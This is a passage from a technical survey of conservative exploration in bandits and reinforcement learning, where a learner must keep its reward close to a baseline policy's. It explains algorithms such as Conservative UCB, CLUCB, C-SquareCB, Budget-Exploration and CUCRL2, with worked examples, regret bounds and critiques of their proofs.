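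*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* presents this as an improvement on the bandit result, where the penalty grows with time through L. The difference is small in practice because, for a fixed δ and the narrower margin, L grows only with ln ln T. The constant can also be very large. With d = 4, α = 0.1, r = 0.5, Δ = 0, and the noise level and other scale factors set to 1, the proof allows almost 3 million baseline rounds before counting the logarithmic factor.

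CLUCB did far better than that in simulation. The test had 100 actions with four features each, and the baseline was the tenth-best action. Each run lasted 40,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. CLUCB played the baseline at first, for less time when α was larger, and then its regret per round approached that of the unconstrained algorithm. CLUCB satisfied the constraint for every α tested, while the unconstrained algorithm violated it in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially at small α.

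### Less wasted caution

That initial stretch is mostly unnecessary, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget, information no real learner has. That version's regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while the regret of the real Conservative UCB was much higher. So nearly all the extra regret in their simulation came from underestimating the budget, and very little from the constraint itself.

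Garcelon and colleagues' first improvement is a better estimate of the total reward from past experiments. Conservative UCB values each arm's past plays at that arm's lower bound, as if every arm had been lucky at the same time. Garcelon and colleagues instead start from the total reward received and subtract a single allowance for luck. Lucky and unlucky rounds largely cancel out over many plays, whichever arms they came from, so this allowance doesn't grow with the number of arms. If a learner has divided its experiments evenly among 100 arms, Conservative UCB's separate margins add up to about seven times this allowance. The learner still needs a lower bound for the arm it is about to play.

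The other remedy concerns what to do when UCB's favourite arm is too expensive. Conservative UCB goes straight back to the baseline, even if some other arm is affordable. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the learner needs 0.45 per round. Three arms have these confidence bounds:

- Arm A lies between 0 and 0.95. UCB would choose it, but it could take 0.45 from the budget, so the learner can't afford it.
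- Arm B lies between 0.40 and 0.80, and could take at most 0.05.
- Arm C lies between 0.52 and 0.58. It is certainly better than the baseline's 0.5, and adds at least 0.07 to the budget.

For this situation, Wu and colleagues had already suggested playing the arm with the highest lower bound, here C, and argued that this could improve the regret by at most a constant factor. Garcelon and colleagues choose the arm with the highest upper bound among those the budget allows, which is B. Arm C refills the budget faster, but B might be the best arm, and the budget is large enough to try it. If no arm the budget allows has an upper bound above the baseline's reward, the learner plays the baseline.

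Neither change improves the order of the regret bound, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten arms each and ran them for a million rounds at α = 0.05. They reported results for the problem where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. Even there, the better estimate alone cut the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, the better choice of arm alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.

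In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, by contrast, choosing the arm better accounted for almost all of the improvement, a 38% cut in regret compared with CLUCB. It performed as well as the version that knows its true budget. In a third test, the learner used real ratings to find out which of 40 jokes a new user likes, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline. At α = 0.01, the new algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret.

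Garcelon and colleagues also adapted the algorithm to a constraint that applies only at fixed checkpoints. In their regret bound for this version, the penalty shrinks as the checkpoints move further apart, eventually leaving only the regret of the unconstrained algorithm. In the joke experiment, regret came closer to the unconstrained level with longer intervals between checkpoints.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) describes another way a learner can waste budget when it also has to estimate the baseline's reward. Suppose a proposed action is identical to the baseline's, and their common reward lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. At α = 0.05, a cautious learner compares the action's lowest value, 0.3, with 95% of the baseline's highest value, 0.665, and concludes that the action might use up 0.365 of the budget. But because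 the two rewards are equal, the action must add at least 0.015 to the budget. Cheng's algorithm avoids this error by evaluating the difference between the two rewards under one set of weights at a time.

Cheng tested this on artificial data with five features and 200 rounds per run, after the learner had seen 20 observations. When those observations covered a variety of actions, the learner fell back to the baseline in 88.2% of rounds with separate comparison and 19.4% with joint comparison. This fell to 0.5% when the learner also re-estimated the total effect of all past choices together as new data arrived. None of these versions broke the constraint.

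Joint comparison helped much less when the earlier observations came only from the baseline, as a company's records often would. The learner then fell back on the baseline in 91.8% of rounds without the refinement and 12.1% with it. These results come from short runs in which rewards were linear, and Cheng doesn't claim that they hold under other conditions.

### Neural networks

Linear rewards are a strong assumption, and every budget test described so far depends on confidence bounds that are hard to obtain for a neural network. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) avoids both. It counts costs instead of rewards, so the learner's cumulative cost may never exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's.

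C-SquareCB predicts the cost of each of the K actions with a neural network or any other prediction method. Every action except the one with the lowest predicted cost gets probability 1/(K + γg), where g is the difference between its predicted cost and the lowest one. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability. With three actions, predicted costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and γ = 100, the probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%. A larger γ means less exploration, and the algorithm raises γ as it gathers data.

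The learner draws an action with these probabilities. It then adds up the predicted losses of its experiments, the known losses of its baseline rounds and a safety margin, and plays the action if the sum is within the limit. The margin relies on the predictions being accurate in total. If a method's squared errors add up to little more than those of the best available predictor, its estimate of the total loss can't be far off, even if no single prediction is guaranteed to be accurate.

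The margin in the theorem is large. After m experiments it is 16√(m(E + ln(4/δ))), where E is an upper bound on the prediction method's excess error and is at least 1. With E = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 37 after one experiment. A learner with a baseline cost of 0.5 and α = 0.1 saves 0.05 per baseline round, so it would need roughly 740 baseline rounds before its second experiment.

For a neural network, Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds and the regret is of order √(KT log T), plus a penalty that grows with log T and, in the worst case, with 1/α². For a second algorithm, C-FastCB, the main term of the regret depends on the total cost of the best policy instead of on T. This helps when good actions have very low costs. If the best policy has a cost of 0.01 per round, its total after 5,000 rounds is 50.

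The experiments turned six public classification datasets into bandit problems. The learner sees an example and names its class, with a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The baseline always names the same class. Over 5,000 rounds, both neural algorithms had lower regret than the conservative linear algorithm on all six datasets. On four of the datasets, with α up to 0.1, Deb and colleagues also compared their algorithms with versions that skip the safety check. They report that their algorithms satisfied the constraint, but they show violation rates only as curves.

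These results are encouraging for neural networks but barely test the theorem. The proof requires a network width of at least order T⁵, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ units for T = 5,000 rounds, and the experiments used a width of 100. Deb and colleagues reply that such a width is sufficient but not necessary, and they found that widths between 10 and 1,000 worked in practice. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it ignores its input and is therefore wrong about most examples when there are many classes. A learner that improves on it soon has a large budget for exploration.

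Tuning is a more practical difficulty. For C-SquareCB, Deb and colleagues tried seven settings of the exploration parameter and three learning rates. This is harmless on a stored dataset, but a company that tuned the algorithm on live customers would lose revenue in every trial run. The constraint doesn't include those losses because it restarts with each run.

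## What the constraint costs in regret

Conservative UCB and CLUCB both incur extra regret to stay safe, on top of the ordinary regret of learning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that most of this extra regret follows from the constraint itself, so a better algorithm could not avoid it. (This is Tianhao Wu, not the Yifan Wu of *Conservative Bandits*.) Their argument reduces to finding the maximum of a curve, and it works for both bandits and MDPs.

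### How much a learner has to save

We can split any run into baseline rounds and exploratory rounds, in which the learner plays something else. Suppose the learner's regret over its first n exploratory rounds is ξ√n. The number ξ measures how hard the problem is to learn, and in a bandit with K arms it is about √K. The best policy earns μ0 + Δ0 per round, so the learner has earned (μ0 + Δ0)n − ξ√n in those rounds. The constraint demands (1 − α)μ0n for them. The shortfall is the difference:

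ξ√n − (αμ0 + Δ0)n.

The learner has to make up this shortfall by playing the baseline. The first term is the reward lost to learning, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. The second grows steadily because, in every round, the constraint allows a loss of αμ0 and the best policy earns Δ0 more than the baseline.

In the five-arm example, K is 5 counting the baseline, μ0 is 0.5 and Δ0 is 0.1. At α = 0.1, the shortfall is √(5n) − 0.15n. It reaches 7 after 20 exploratory rounds, peaks at 8.3 after 56 and returns to zero after 222. From then on, the exploratory rounds earn enough reward to meet the constraint on their own. The peak is the same whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million, which is why T drops out of the calculation.

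In general, the peak comes at n = ξ²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)²), and its height is ξ²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)). Each baseline round adds αμ0 to the budget, so dividing the height by αμ0 gives the number of baseline rounds. Each of those adds Δ0 to the regret, so the surcharge is

ξ²Δ0 / (4αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

In the example, the learner needs 167 baseline rounds, which add about 17 to its regret.

### Why no algorithm can avoid it

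The exploratory rounds alone are a run of an unconstrained learner. For every such learner, there is some environment in which its regret after n rounds is at least ξ√n. Yang and colleagues choose n at the peak of the curve. In that environment, the learner falls short by at least the height of the peak, so it must have played the baseline often enough to cover the shortfall.

It follows that any learner that keeps to the constraint has, in some environment, a regret of at least the larger of

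ξ√T and ξ²Δ0 / (αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)),

where the bound leaves out constant factors such as the 4. In the example, the hard environment has gaps of roughly √(K/n), which is 0.3 at the peak. The best arm has mean 0.6 and the others about 0.3, well below the 0.45 that the constraint requires.

If we ignore constants, the constraint in the example adds about 67 to the regret at α = 0.1 and about 950 at α = 0.01. The ordinary regret of learning, √(KT), is about 224 for 10,000 rounds. At α = 0.1 the constraint therefore adds less than a third of that amount, but at α = 0.01 it adds more regret than learning does until the run reaches about 180,000 rounds.

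The bound applies only to runs that are long enough, which means at least about 9,600 rounds when α = 0.01. In a shorter run, the learner can keep its regret below the bound by never exploring. For example, always playing the baseline for 5,000 rounds gives a regret of 500.

### A good baseline makes the constraint cheap

The surcharge depends heavily on how good the baseline is. For five arms with μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and again without constants, the formula gives:

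| Baseline gap Δ0 | Baseline rounds needed | Regret they add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 182 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 667 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 1,667 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 1,961 | 2 |

A learner with a better baseline needs more baseline rounds, because finding the best arm brings in less extra reward to offset the losses from further exploration. But as the baseline improves, the number of these rounds levels off at K/(αμ0)², which is 2,000 here, while the regret from each one keeps falling with Δ0. The learner can therefore play an almost optimal baseline for 2,000 rounds and lose very little reward.

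The extra regret never exceeds K/(αμ0), or 100 in this example, however bad the baseline is. It reaches half that limit when the baseline's gap Δ0 equals αμ0, the loss per round that the constraint permits. A baseline therefore counts as good here if its gap is small compared with that loss. At α = 0.01, a gap of 0.001 still adds about 167.

Wu and colleagues had noticed part of this effect. They pointed out that if the default arm is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse, the learner soon discards those arms and loses little in its baseline rounds. But the penalty in their worst-case bound for Conservative UCB doesn't depend on the baseline gap.

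### Algorithms that match the bound

Yang and colleagues also give two algorithms whose regret matches the lower bound in ordinary bandits, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Budget-Exploration is BudgetFirst with a shorter saving phase. It calculates the peak in advance, plays the baseline until it has saved that much, and runs an unconstrained algorithm from then on.

BudgetFirst plays the baseline until it has built up enough slack to cover UCB's regret over the whole run, although exploration starts making up for its own losses long before the end. With constants ignored and α = 0.1, BudgetFirst needs about 4,500 baseline rounds in a run of 10,000 and 45,000 in a run of a million, while Budget-Exploration needs 667 in both.

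These figures make the algorithm look better than it is, because the constants are large. The main term of UCB's explicit regret bound is 8√(KT ln T), which makes ξ² equal to 64K ln T. The formula for the peak then gives about 98,000 baseline rounds in a run of 10,000, and about 147,000 in a run of a million. The number of baseline rounds therefore still grows with the logarithm of T, and a company that relied on the proven bound would never start exploring in the shorter run.

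Budget-Exploration also needs Δ0 as an input, the gap between the baseline and the best policy, which the learner hasn't found yet. Yang and colleagues concede that this requirement may be restrictive. Setting Δ0 to zero would be safe, but the learner would then need 2,000 baseline rounds in the example instead of 667, and its penalty would grow with 1/(αμ0)², like the one for adversarial rewards.

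LCBCE ("lower confidence bound for conservative exploration") does without Δ0. It works with any unconstrained algorithm that can put a lower bound on the expected reward of each policy it proposes. Suppose the learner has played the baseline N0 times and explored m times, and let λ1, …, λm+1 be the lower bounds for the m policies it has explored and the one it might play next. If it plays the proposed policy, its total will be at least N0μ0 + λ1 + … + λm+1, and the constraint demands (1 − α)μ0(N0 + m + 1). The learner can therefore safely explore if

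αμ0N0 ≥ the sum of (1 − α)μ0 − λk over k = 1, …, m + 1.

The left side is what the baseline rounds have saved, and the right side is the most that exploration could have used up. If the condition fails, the learner plays the baseline.

In an ordinary bandit, this is the same test that Conservative UCB applies, so the advance is in the proof and its generality. Yang and colleagues assume that the total error of the lower bounds, like the regret, is at most about ξ√n. The learner's calculated shortfall is then at most 2ξ√n − (αμ0 + Δ0)n. Doubling the first term quadruples the peak, so not knowing how good the best policy is raises it by only a constant factor.

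### The price in other settings

The argument depends on the problem only through ξ, so the extra regret from the constraint can be derived from the regret of any unconstrained learner. In the table, P is Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)), and all entries omit constants and logarithms. In the MDP rows, T is the number of episodes, each H steps long, and μ0 and Δ0 are rewards per episode.

| Setting | Regret of learning | Surcharge for the constraint |
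|---|---|---|
| Bandit with K arms | √(KT) | K × P |
| Linear bandit with d features | d√T | d² × P |
| MDP with S states and A actions | √(H³SAT) | H³SA × P |
| MDP with linear structure and d features | between √(d²H³T) and √(d³H⁴T) | between d²H³ × P and d³H⁴ × P |

In the first three rows, the upper and lower bounds match, so CLUCB already had the best possible order of regret for linear bandits. For tabular MDPs, the regret added by the constraint is smaller than the best earlier algorithm's by a factor of SH².

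The last row covers MDPs with too many states to list, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features. The gap between the upper and lower bounds there comes from the unconstrained algorithm that Yang and colleagues start from, not from the constraint. That algorithm's regret bound does not match the lower bound for learning, and the difference carries over to the bound on the regret that the constraint adds.

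### Stricter limits for longer runs

A manager who plans a longer run may also want a smaller α. If αμ0 is much smaller than Δ0, the regret added by the constraint is close to K/(αμ0). This exceeds the regret of ordinary learning, √(KT), when the total loss the constraint permits, αμ0T, is less than √(KT). For the five arms, this happens when α is below about 4.5% over 10,000 rounds, or below about 0.45% over a million.

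Wu and colleagues consider an α that shrinks like 1/Tᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, which adds regret of order Tᵃ in the worst case. This added regret eventually becomes negligible next to √T if a is below 1/2, but eventually dominates if a is above 1/2. At a = 1, the worst-case regret is linear in T.

The lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved in 2016 explains why regret rises so much when the permitted loss is small. With K alternatives to the baseline, regret in some environment is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ0) and √(KT)/7.2, subject to conditions that rule out very short runs. For four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, this minimum is 28 at α = 0.01 and 155 at α = 0.001. The learning term, √(KT)/7.2, sets the minimum in the first case, and the constraint term sets it in the second.

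Consider the case of α = 0.001. Over 10,000 rounds the learner may lose 5 in total compared with the baseline. Suppose all four alternatives have mean 0.3, which is 0.2 below the baseline, and the rewards are noisy. To rule out that one of them is really at 0.7, the learner needs roughly six plays of each. That makes 25 plays, which cost 0.2 apiece and use up the whole 5. Checking for an improvement smaller than 0.2 takes more plays and costs more in total, so the learner can't afford it. If such an improvement exists, the learner may miss it and forgo up to 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over the run. (The proof guarantees only 155 of this because its constants are loose.)

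This proof uses only the total reward after the last round, and only in expectation. An algorithm that has to meet the constraint only at the end therefore faces the same worst-case order of regret as one that has to meet it after every round. The large advantage that Unbalanced MOSS had in the simulations is limited to constant and logarithmic factors.

Yang and colleagues find that their lower bound covers more cases than the 2016 one. When the constraint dominates, the hard environments in the 2016 proof all have a baseline gap of at least 13αμ0. For such poor baselines the two bounds agree up to a constant, but only the newer one shows how the extra regret from the constraint shrinks when the baseline is good.

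### A fixed loss when every reward is visible

A more cautious manager might ask for constant regret to the baseline, such as a total loss of no more than 1 however long the run. Whether the learner can meet this limit without adding too much regret against the best policy depends on what feedback it receives.

With full information, the learner sees after each round what every option, or "expert", would have earned, as an investor can see the prices of shares they don't own. The learner divides its weight among the experts and earns the weighted average of their rewards, which an adversary may choose.

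*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) shows that standard algorithms for this setting don't protect a baseline. In its example, two options take turns earning 1 and 0. Over T rounds, each earns T/2, and so does a learner that always splits its weight evenly. A standard algorithm shifts weight of about 1/√T towards the option that has just won, which is about to lose. This happens every second round, so after 10,000 rounds the algorithm is about 50 behind the even split. For a broad class of such algorithms, the regret to the best option times the regret to the average is at least of order T in the worst case.

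Even-Dar and colleagues avoid this trade-off with Phased Aggression, which takes more risk only after it has gained on the baseline. It starts from an ordinary algorithm with regret of at most R. In the first phase, that algorithm gets a share 1/R of the weight and the baseline gets the rest, so the learner can lose at most 1 to the baseline. Once the best option is 2R ahead of the baseline, the ordinary algorithm is at least R ahead, and its share has given the learner a surplus of at least 1. The learner then restarts the algorithm with twice the share. It can lose 2 in this second phase, but the surplus covers 1 of that. In the third phase it can lose 4 but starts with a surplus of at least 3, so its net loss to the baseline is still at most 1.

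The regret to the baseline never exceeds 1. The regret to the best option is at most 2R(log₂R + 1), which is about 1,530 for R = 100. That increase is large at this size, but it is only a logarithmic factor as runs get longer. Even-Dar and colleagues also prove that some increase is unavoidable, because any algorithm with regret of order √T to the best option has regret of order √T to the average in the worst case.

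*The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) gives the exact trade-off for two options. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that treats both options equally can limit its regret to about 40 against either. If its regret to the baseline must be at most 1, the limit for the other option rises to about 195. If its regret to the baseline must be exactly zero, the learner can never shift weight away from the baseline, because any shift risks a loss, and its regret to the other option can reach the full 10,000.

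Wu and colleagues conclude from this literature, which also includes a 2014 paper by Sani, Neu and Lazaric, that a learner with full information can keep constant regret relative to a fixed default with essentially no increase in its regret relative to the best action.

### A fixed loss when only the chosen reward is visible

The website's manager never finds out what a visitor would have done on a different page. For this bandit setting, Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, worked out which combinations of guarantees are possible. Let Bi be the learner's worst-case regret with arm i as comparator. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a list of such targets exactly when, for every arm i,

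Bi ≥ the sum of T/Bj over all other arms j,

or Bi is at least T, which is no guarantee at all. With two arms, the condition says that the two regrets multiplied together must be at least T. Over 10,000 rounds, the two settings compare as follows. The middle column comes from Koolen's formula and the last one ignores constants.

| Regret to the baseline | Regret to the other arm, all rewards visible | Regret to the other arm, only the chosen reward visible |
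|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 195 | 10,000 |

The reason is the same as in the example with a permitted loss of 5. An investor can watch a share without buying it, but a bandit learner observes an arm's reward only by playing it, so it risks a loss each time it tries an arm that might be worse than the baseline. If it may lose only a fixed amount in total, it can gather only a limited amount of information about such arms, and it will miss improvements too small to detect with that information. Missing an improvement adds the same expected regret in every later round.

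With the five arms, 10,000 rounds and the same regret target B for all four alternatives, the baseline's target B0 must be at least 40,000/B. If every arm has the same target, that target is 200. Lowering the baseline's target to 100 raises the others to 400, and lowering it to 10 raises them to 4,000. At 4, the others reach 10,000, the number of rounds, and the guarantee is empty. If the baseline's target stays at 10 and the run becomes 100 times as long, the other targets also become 100 times as large, so the regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

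A conservative constraint avoids this because the loss it permits grows with the length of the run. Setting B0 to αμ0T gives B = 4/(αμ0), which does not depend on T and is the extra regret from the 2016 lower bound.

Unbalanced MOSS achieves these combinations by penalizing the alternatives more than the baseline. It lowers each arm's score by Bi/T, so with targets of 100 and 400 the baseline's score drops by 0.01 and each alternative's by 0.04. It also stops adding a margin for uncertainty to an alternative's score after 625 plays, compared with 10,000 for the baseline. The algorithm therefore doesn't play an alternative that looks only slightly better than the baseline.

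The constants in Lattimore's theorem are large, with a factor of 8 in the lower bound and 252 in the upper, so the figures above indicate orders of magnitude. But his simulations show the same pattern. With ten arms over 5,000 rounds, the unbalanced algorithm beat ordinary MOSS when the best arm was one of the two with the lowest targets, and did worse when the best arm was any of the other eight.

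Lattimore's theorem is about protecting a single arm, so it doesn't contradict the result of Müller and colleagues, whose baseline plays every arm.

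## Reinforcement learning, where exploring changes the state

A bandit learner can always restore its budget, because every baseline round adds αμ0 to it, whatever the learner did before. This is not true in an MDP, because the learner's experiments change the state, and when it returns to the baseline policy, that policy has to start from the state they led to.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis of this problem. One of its test problems is a shop that can store up to six items. Every month the manager decides how many to order. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, storing an item costs 1, and selling one brings in 8. The baseline policy restocks to four items whenever the stock falls below four.

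Suppose the learner skips an order and customers empty the shelf. The baseline's first order is then four items and costs 12, but it would have cost only 8 with two items left. If the learner instead fills the shop with six items, the baseline starts from a state it would never have reached by itself.

The way back can be much longer in other MDPs. An action can look safe when the learner takes it but lead to states where the baseline earns little for a long time, so the budget keeps shrinking after the experiment ends.

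### Four versions of the constraint

The bandit constraint adds up the mean rewards of the arms played. An MDP has no single counterpart to an arm's mean, and Garcelon and colleagues consider four ways to replace it.

The first constraint uses a policy's gain, its average reward per step in the long run. If the learner follows policy πi at step i, the sum of the gains of π1, …, πt must be at least (1 − α) times t times the baseline's gain. But a policy can earn far less than its gain for a long time. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then almost 1 per step has a gain close to 1, so a learner could follow it for 900 steps, earn nothing and still satisfy the constraint.

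The constraint could instead compare the rewards that the learner actually receives with those that the baseline would have received. Garcelon and colleagues reject this version because even the best policy would sometimes violate it through bad luck, so no learner can guarantee it. Du and colleagues could enforce a constraint on received rewards in bandits because their baseline's reward is known and constant. Allowing for luck requires slack of order √t, and Garcelon and colleagues object that this makes the constraint looser over time. The slack does grow in absolute terms, but the loss that the constraint already permits grows in proportion to t, so the slack matters less and less in a long run.

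Taking expectations on both sides removes the effect of luck. The learner's expected total, averaged over everything that could have happened, including its own choices, must then be at least 1 − α times the baseline's expected total from the same starting state. This version accounts for the learner ending up in different states from the baseline, but the learner can't check it because it sees only one of the runs being averaged. It could build a model of the MDP and simulate its own behavior there, but that would take an enormous amount of computation. The errors would also add up over t steps faster than the model improves, so the estimate would get worse as the run got longer.

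Garcelon and colleagues use a conditional expectation. They treat the sequence of policies that the learner has actually followed as a fixed schedule. If the learner has followed policy A for 30 steps and the baseline for 50, running this schedule afresh from the starting state must earn, on average, at least 1 − α times what 80 steps of the baseline would earn on average. The schedule itself is random, because the learner chose it in response to what it saw, so the constraint has to hold with high probability.

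This is the closest counterpart to Wu and colleagues' rule for bandits. Like that rule, it doesn't protect the shop's actual bank balance in an unlucky year.

### How CUCRL2 works

The learner now needs a way to check this constraint before each experiment. Garcelon and colleagues build their algorithm, CUCRL2 ("conservative UCRL2"), on UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm for MDPs from 2010. It works in phases and follows a single policy throughout each one. At the start of a phase, it does the following:

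1. It builds a confidence set of MDPs. For every state and action, it computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed. The set contains every MDP that agrees with these figures up to a margin, which shrinks as the learner visits the state and action more often.
2. It looks for the highest gain that any policy has in any MDP in the set. The policy that achieves this is the optimistic policy, the one UCRL2 would follow.
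3. It computes the lowest gain that this same policy has in any MDP in the set.
4. It adds up the least that its past policies and the proposed one could earn, and compares the sum with 1 − α times the most that the baseline could have earned.
5. If the sum is large enough, it follows the optimistic policy for this phase. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

Baseline phases are more useful in an MDP than in a bandit. A bandit learner that already knows the baseline's mean learns nothing by playing it, but an MDP baseline visits many states, and the data it collects narrow the confidence set for every policy that takes the same actions in those states.

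Step 4 needs a way to turn a gain into a total over a limited number of steps. The difference between the two comes from the starting state, and a policy's bias measures it. In the shop, the baseline's bias is exactly 12 higher with four items in stock than with none. In both cases it has four items after ordering, so everything that follows has the same probabilities, and the only difference is the first order. Over T steps from state s, a policy with gain g and bias h earns on average

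Tg + h(s) − E[h(s′)],

where s′ is the state after the last step. The span of the bias, sp(h), is the difference between its highest and lowest values. Wherever the policy starts and ends, its expected total therefore lies between Tg − sp(h) and Tg + sp(h).

### Deriving the test

Let phase j last Tj steps, and let gj and hj be the pessimistic gain and bias of the policy in that phase. Over k phases the learner's schedule earns at least the sum of Tjgj − sp(hj). The baseline, whose gain gb and bias hb the learner knows, earns at most gb times the total number of steps, plus sp(hb). Putting both into the constraint gives the test:

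the sum over all k phases of [Tj(gj − (1 − α)gb) − sp(hj)], minus (1 − α)sp(hb), must be at least 0.

A past baseline phase contributes αgbTj − sp(hb), where αgbTj is the familiar refill and sp(hb) is the possible loss from starting the baseline in a bad state.

The test in the paper's main text has gb instead of (1 − α)gb for the past phases and omits the span of the proposed policy. This must be a slip, because a baseline phase would then contribute only −sp(hb), so the budget would never grow and the learner would follow the baseline forever. The appendix version, which the regret proof uses, agrees with the derivation above.

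The learner also doesn't know how long the new phase will last. UCRL2 ends a phase when the learner has visited some state-action pair as often in that phase as in all earlier phases together. CUCRL2 also ends a phase once it is one step longer than the previous one, which caps the possible shortfall. If the proposed policy's pessimistic gain is below (1 − α)gb, the learner counts the shortfall over the longest possible phase. If it is above, the learner counts no surplus, because the phase might end immediately.

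The span makes this test much harder to pass than the bandit test. Garcelon and colleagues rescale the shop's rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which gives the baseline a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. At α = 0.1, each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the budget, so a baseline phase must last at least 12 steps to offset the span and produce a net increase.

Suppose the phases last 1, 2, 3, … steps and the first experimental policy might earn nothing. If we ignore a small allowance for numerical error, the learner needs 41 baseline phases, or 861 steps, before it can run an experiment of 42 steps. That is about 20 baseline steps for each experimental step, compared with nine in a bandit. Much of this caution is unnecessary, because the learner deducts the span for every baseline phase, even when the previous phase was also baseline and no experiment has just changed the state.

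### What the guarantee costs

Garcelon and colleagues state that, with high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the constraint at every step and has regret of order √T, the same order as UCRL2's. Regret here means T times the best gain, minus the learner's total reward.

The number of baseline steps may itself grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors, whereas conservative bandit algorithms need a number that grows only like log T. The difference comes from the span, which the learner deducts from its budget once per phase. Since each phase is at most one step longer than the last, a run of 70,000 steps has at least 374 phases, and a run 100 times as long has at least 3,740. The √T growth is only an upper bound, though, and Garcelon and colleagues don't prove that every learner needs that many baseline steps.

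The bound is also very loose. For an MDP with seven states, seven actions and the shop's baseline figures, it allows almost a billion baseline steps in a run of 70,000 steps at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This calculation assumes the best possible case, in which any policy gets from any state to any other in a single step.

A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes an ergodic MDP, where every policy keeps returning to every state, so no trap can exist. UCRL2 needs only a communicating MDP, where some policy can get from any state to any other. UCRL2's regret bound depends on the diameter D, the longest time needed to get from one state to another when using the fastest policy for that pair. CUCRL2's bound also depends on a worst-case diameter Υ, the longest time needed when using the slowest policy.

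These can be very different. Suppose a learner in a corridor with ten positions moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. (A move into an end wall leaves it in place.) If it always chooses right, it gets from the left end to the right end in about 11 steps on average. If it always chooses left, it still gets there eventually through repeated slips, but this takes about 545 million steps on average.

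The asymmetry comes from pessimism. An optimistic learner only has to consider the policy that gets back quickest. A conservative learner has to bound its own past reward from below, so it must evaluate the policies it actually followed, and some of those may take a very long time to leave a bad region. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether ergodicity and the worst-case diameter are unavoidable in conservative exploration without restarts.

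### The shop and the machines

The best policy in the shop has a gain of 0.603 per step, 0.038 more than the baseline. Following the baseline for all 70,000 steps of the experiment would give a regret of about 2,660. Garcelon and colleagues ran CUCRL2 and UCRL2 100 times each and varied α.

At first, CUCRL2's regret grew as fast as the baseline's, because it had no budget to play any other policy. Then it began to alternate between the baseline and optimistic policies, and eventually it behaved like UCRL2. This happened sooner for larger α. UCRL2 learned faster throughout, but it violated the constraint in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. CUCRL2 did not violate the constraint at any α.

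The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, for two reasons. First, the learner re-evaluated all its past policies in every phase, using the latest data. This improves the budget estimate but breaks the regret proof, which needs each estimate to depend only on data from before the policy ran. Second, the shop isn't ergodic. If the manager never orders, the shelf empties and stays empty, so the worst-case diameter is infinite. The shop is still communicating, because a different policy can always restock. The algorithm's success here is therefore a small piece of evidence that conservative learning can work without ergodicity.

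Garcelon and colleagues also tried a harder problem with 121 states and four actions: maintaining a machine with several components that share a load. The baseline picks a random action 30% of the time and otherwise replaces components when they reach a certain level of wear. The baseline's gain is 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the best policy. With α = 0.001, the learner must lose less than 0.001 per step relative to the baseline. UCRL2 violated this constraint 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps, and the whole system broke down several times. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint.

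### Episodes bring the bandit back

Much of this difficulty disappears if the learner acts in episodes. An episode lasts H steps, after which the learner returns to the start, whatever state it has got itself into. A policy's value V is its expected total reward over one episode. The constraint after k episodes is then

V(π1) + … + V(πk) ≥ (1 − α)kV(πb),

where πj is the policy in episode j and πb is the baseline. This is the bandit constraint with policies as arms. Every baseline episode adds αV(πb) to the budget, because the baseline starts from the usual place.

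The number of policies is far too large to learn about each one separately, so the learner shares data between them. Garcelon and colleagues adapt UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for episodic MDPs. To find a lower bound for a policy, the learner works backwards from the last step. If the policy takes action a in state s at step h, the lower bound from there on is

vh(s) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) vh+1(s′).

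Here r̂ and p̂ are the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states s′, and b is a margin for the uncertainty in both. The value after the last step is zero. The learner adds up these lower bounds, counting baseline episodes at their known value. If the sum satisfies the constraint, the learner follows the optimistic policy for the episode. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

The number of episodes that use the baseline policy now grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes, as in bandits, and the proof does not require ergodicity. Yang and colleagues later reduced the penalty to the best possible order.

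Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-by-four grid with a start, a goal and a pit. The reward is −2 for each move, 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for falling into the pit. The baseline takes a path around the pit but wanders near the goal. At α = 0.05, ordinary UCB-VI violated the constraint 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes, about a tenth of the run.

### StepMix: a limit for every episode

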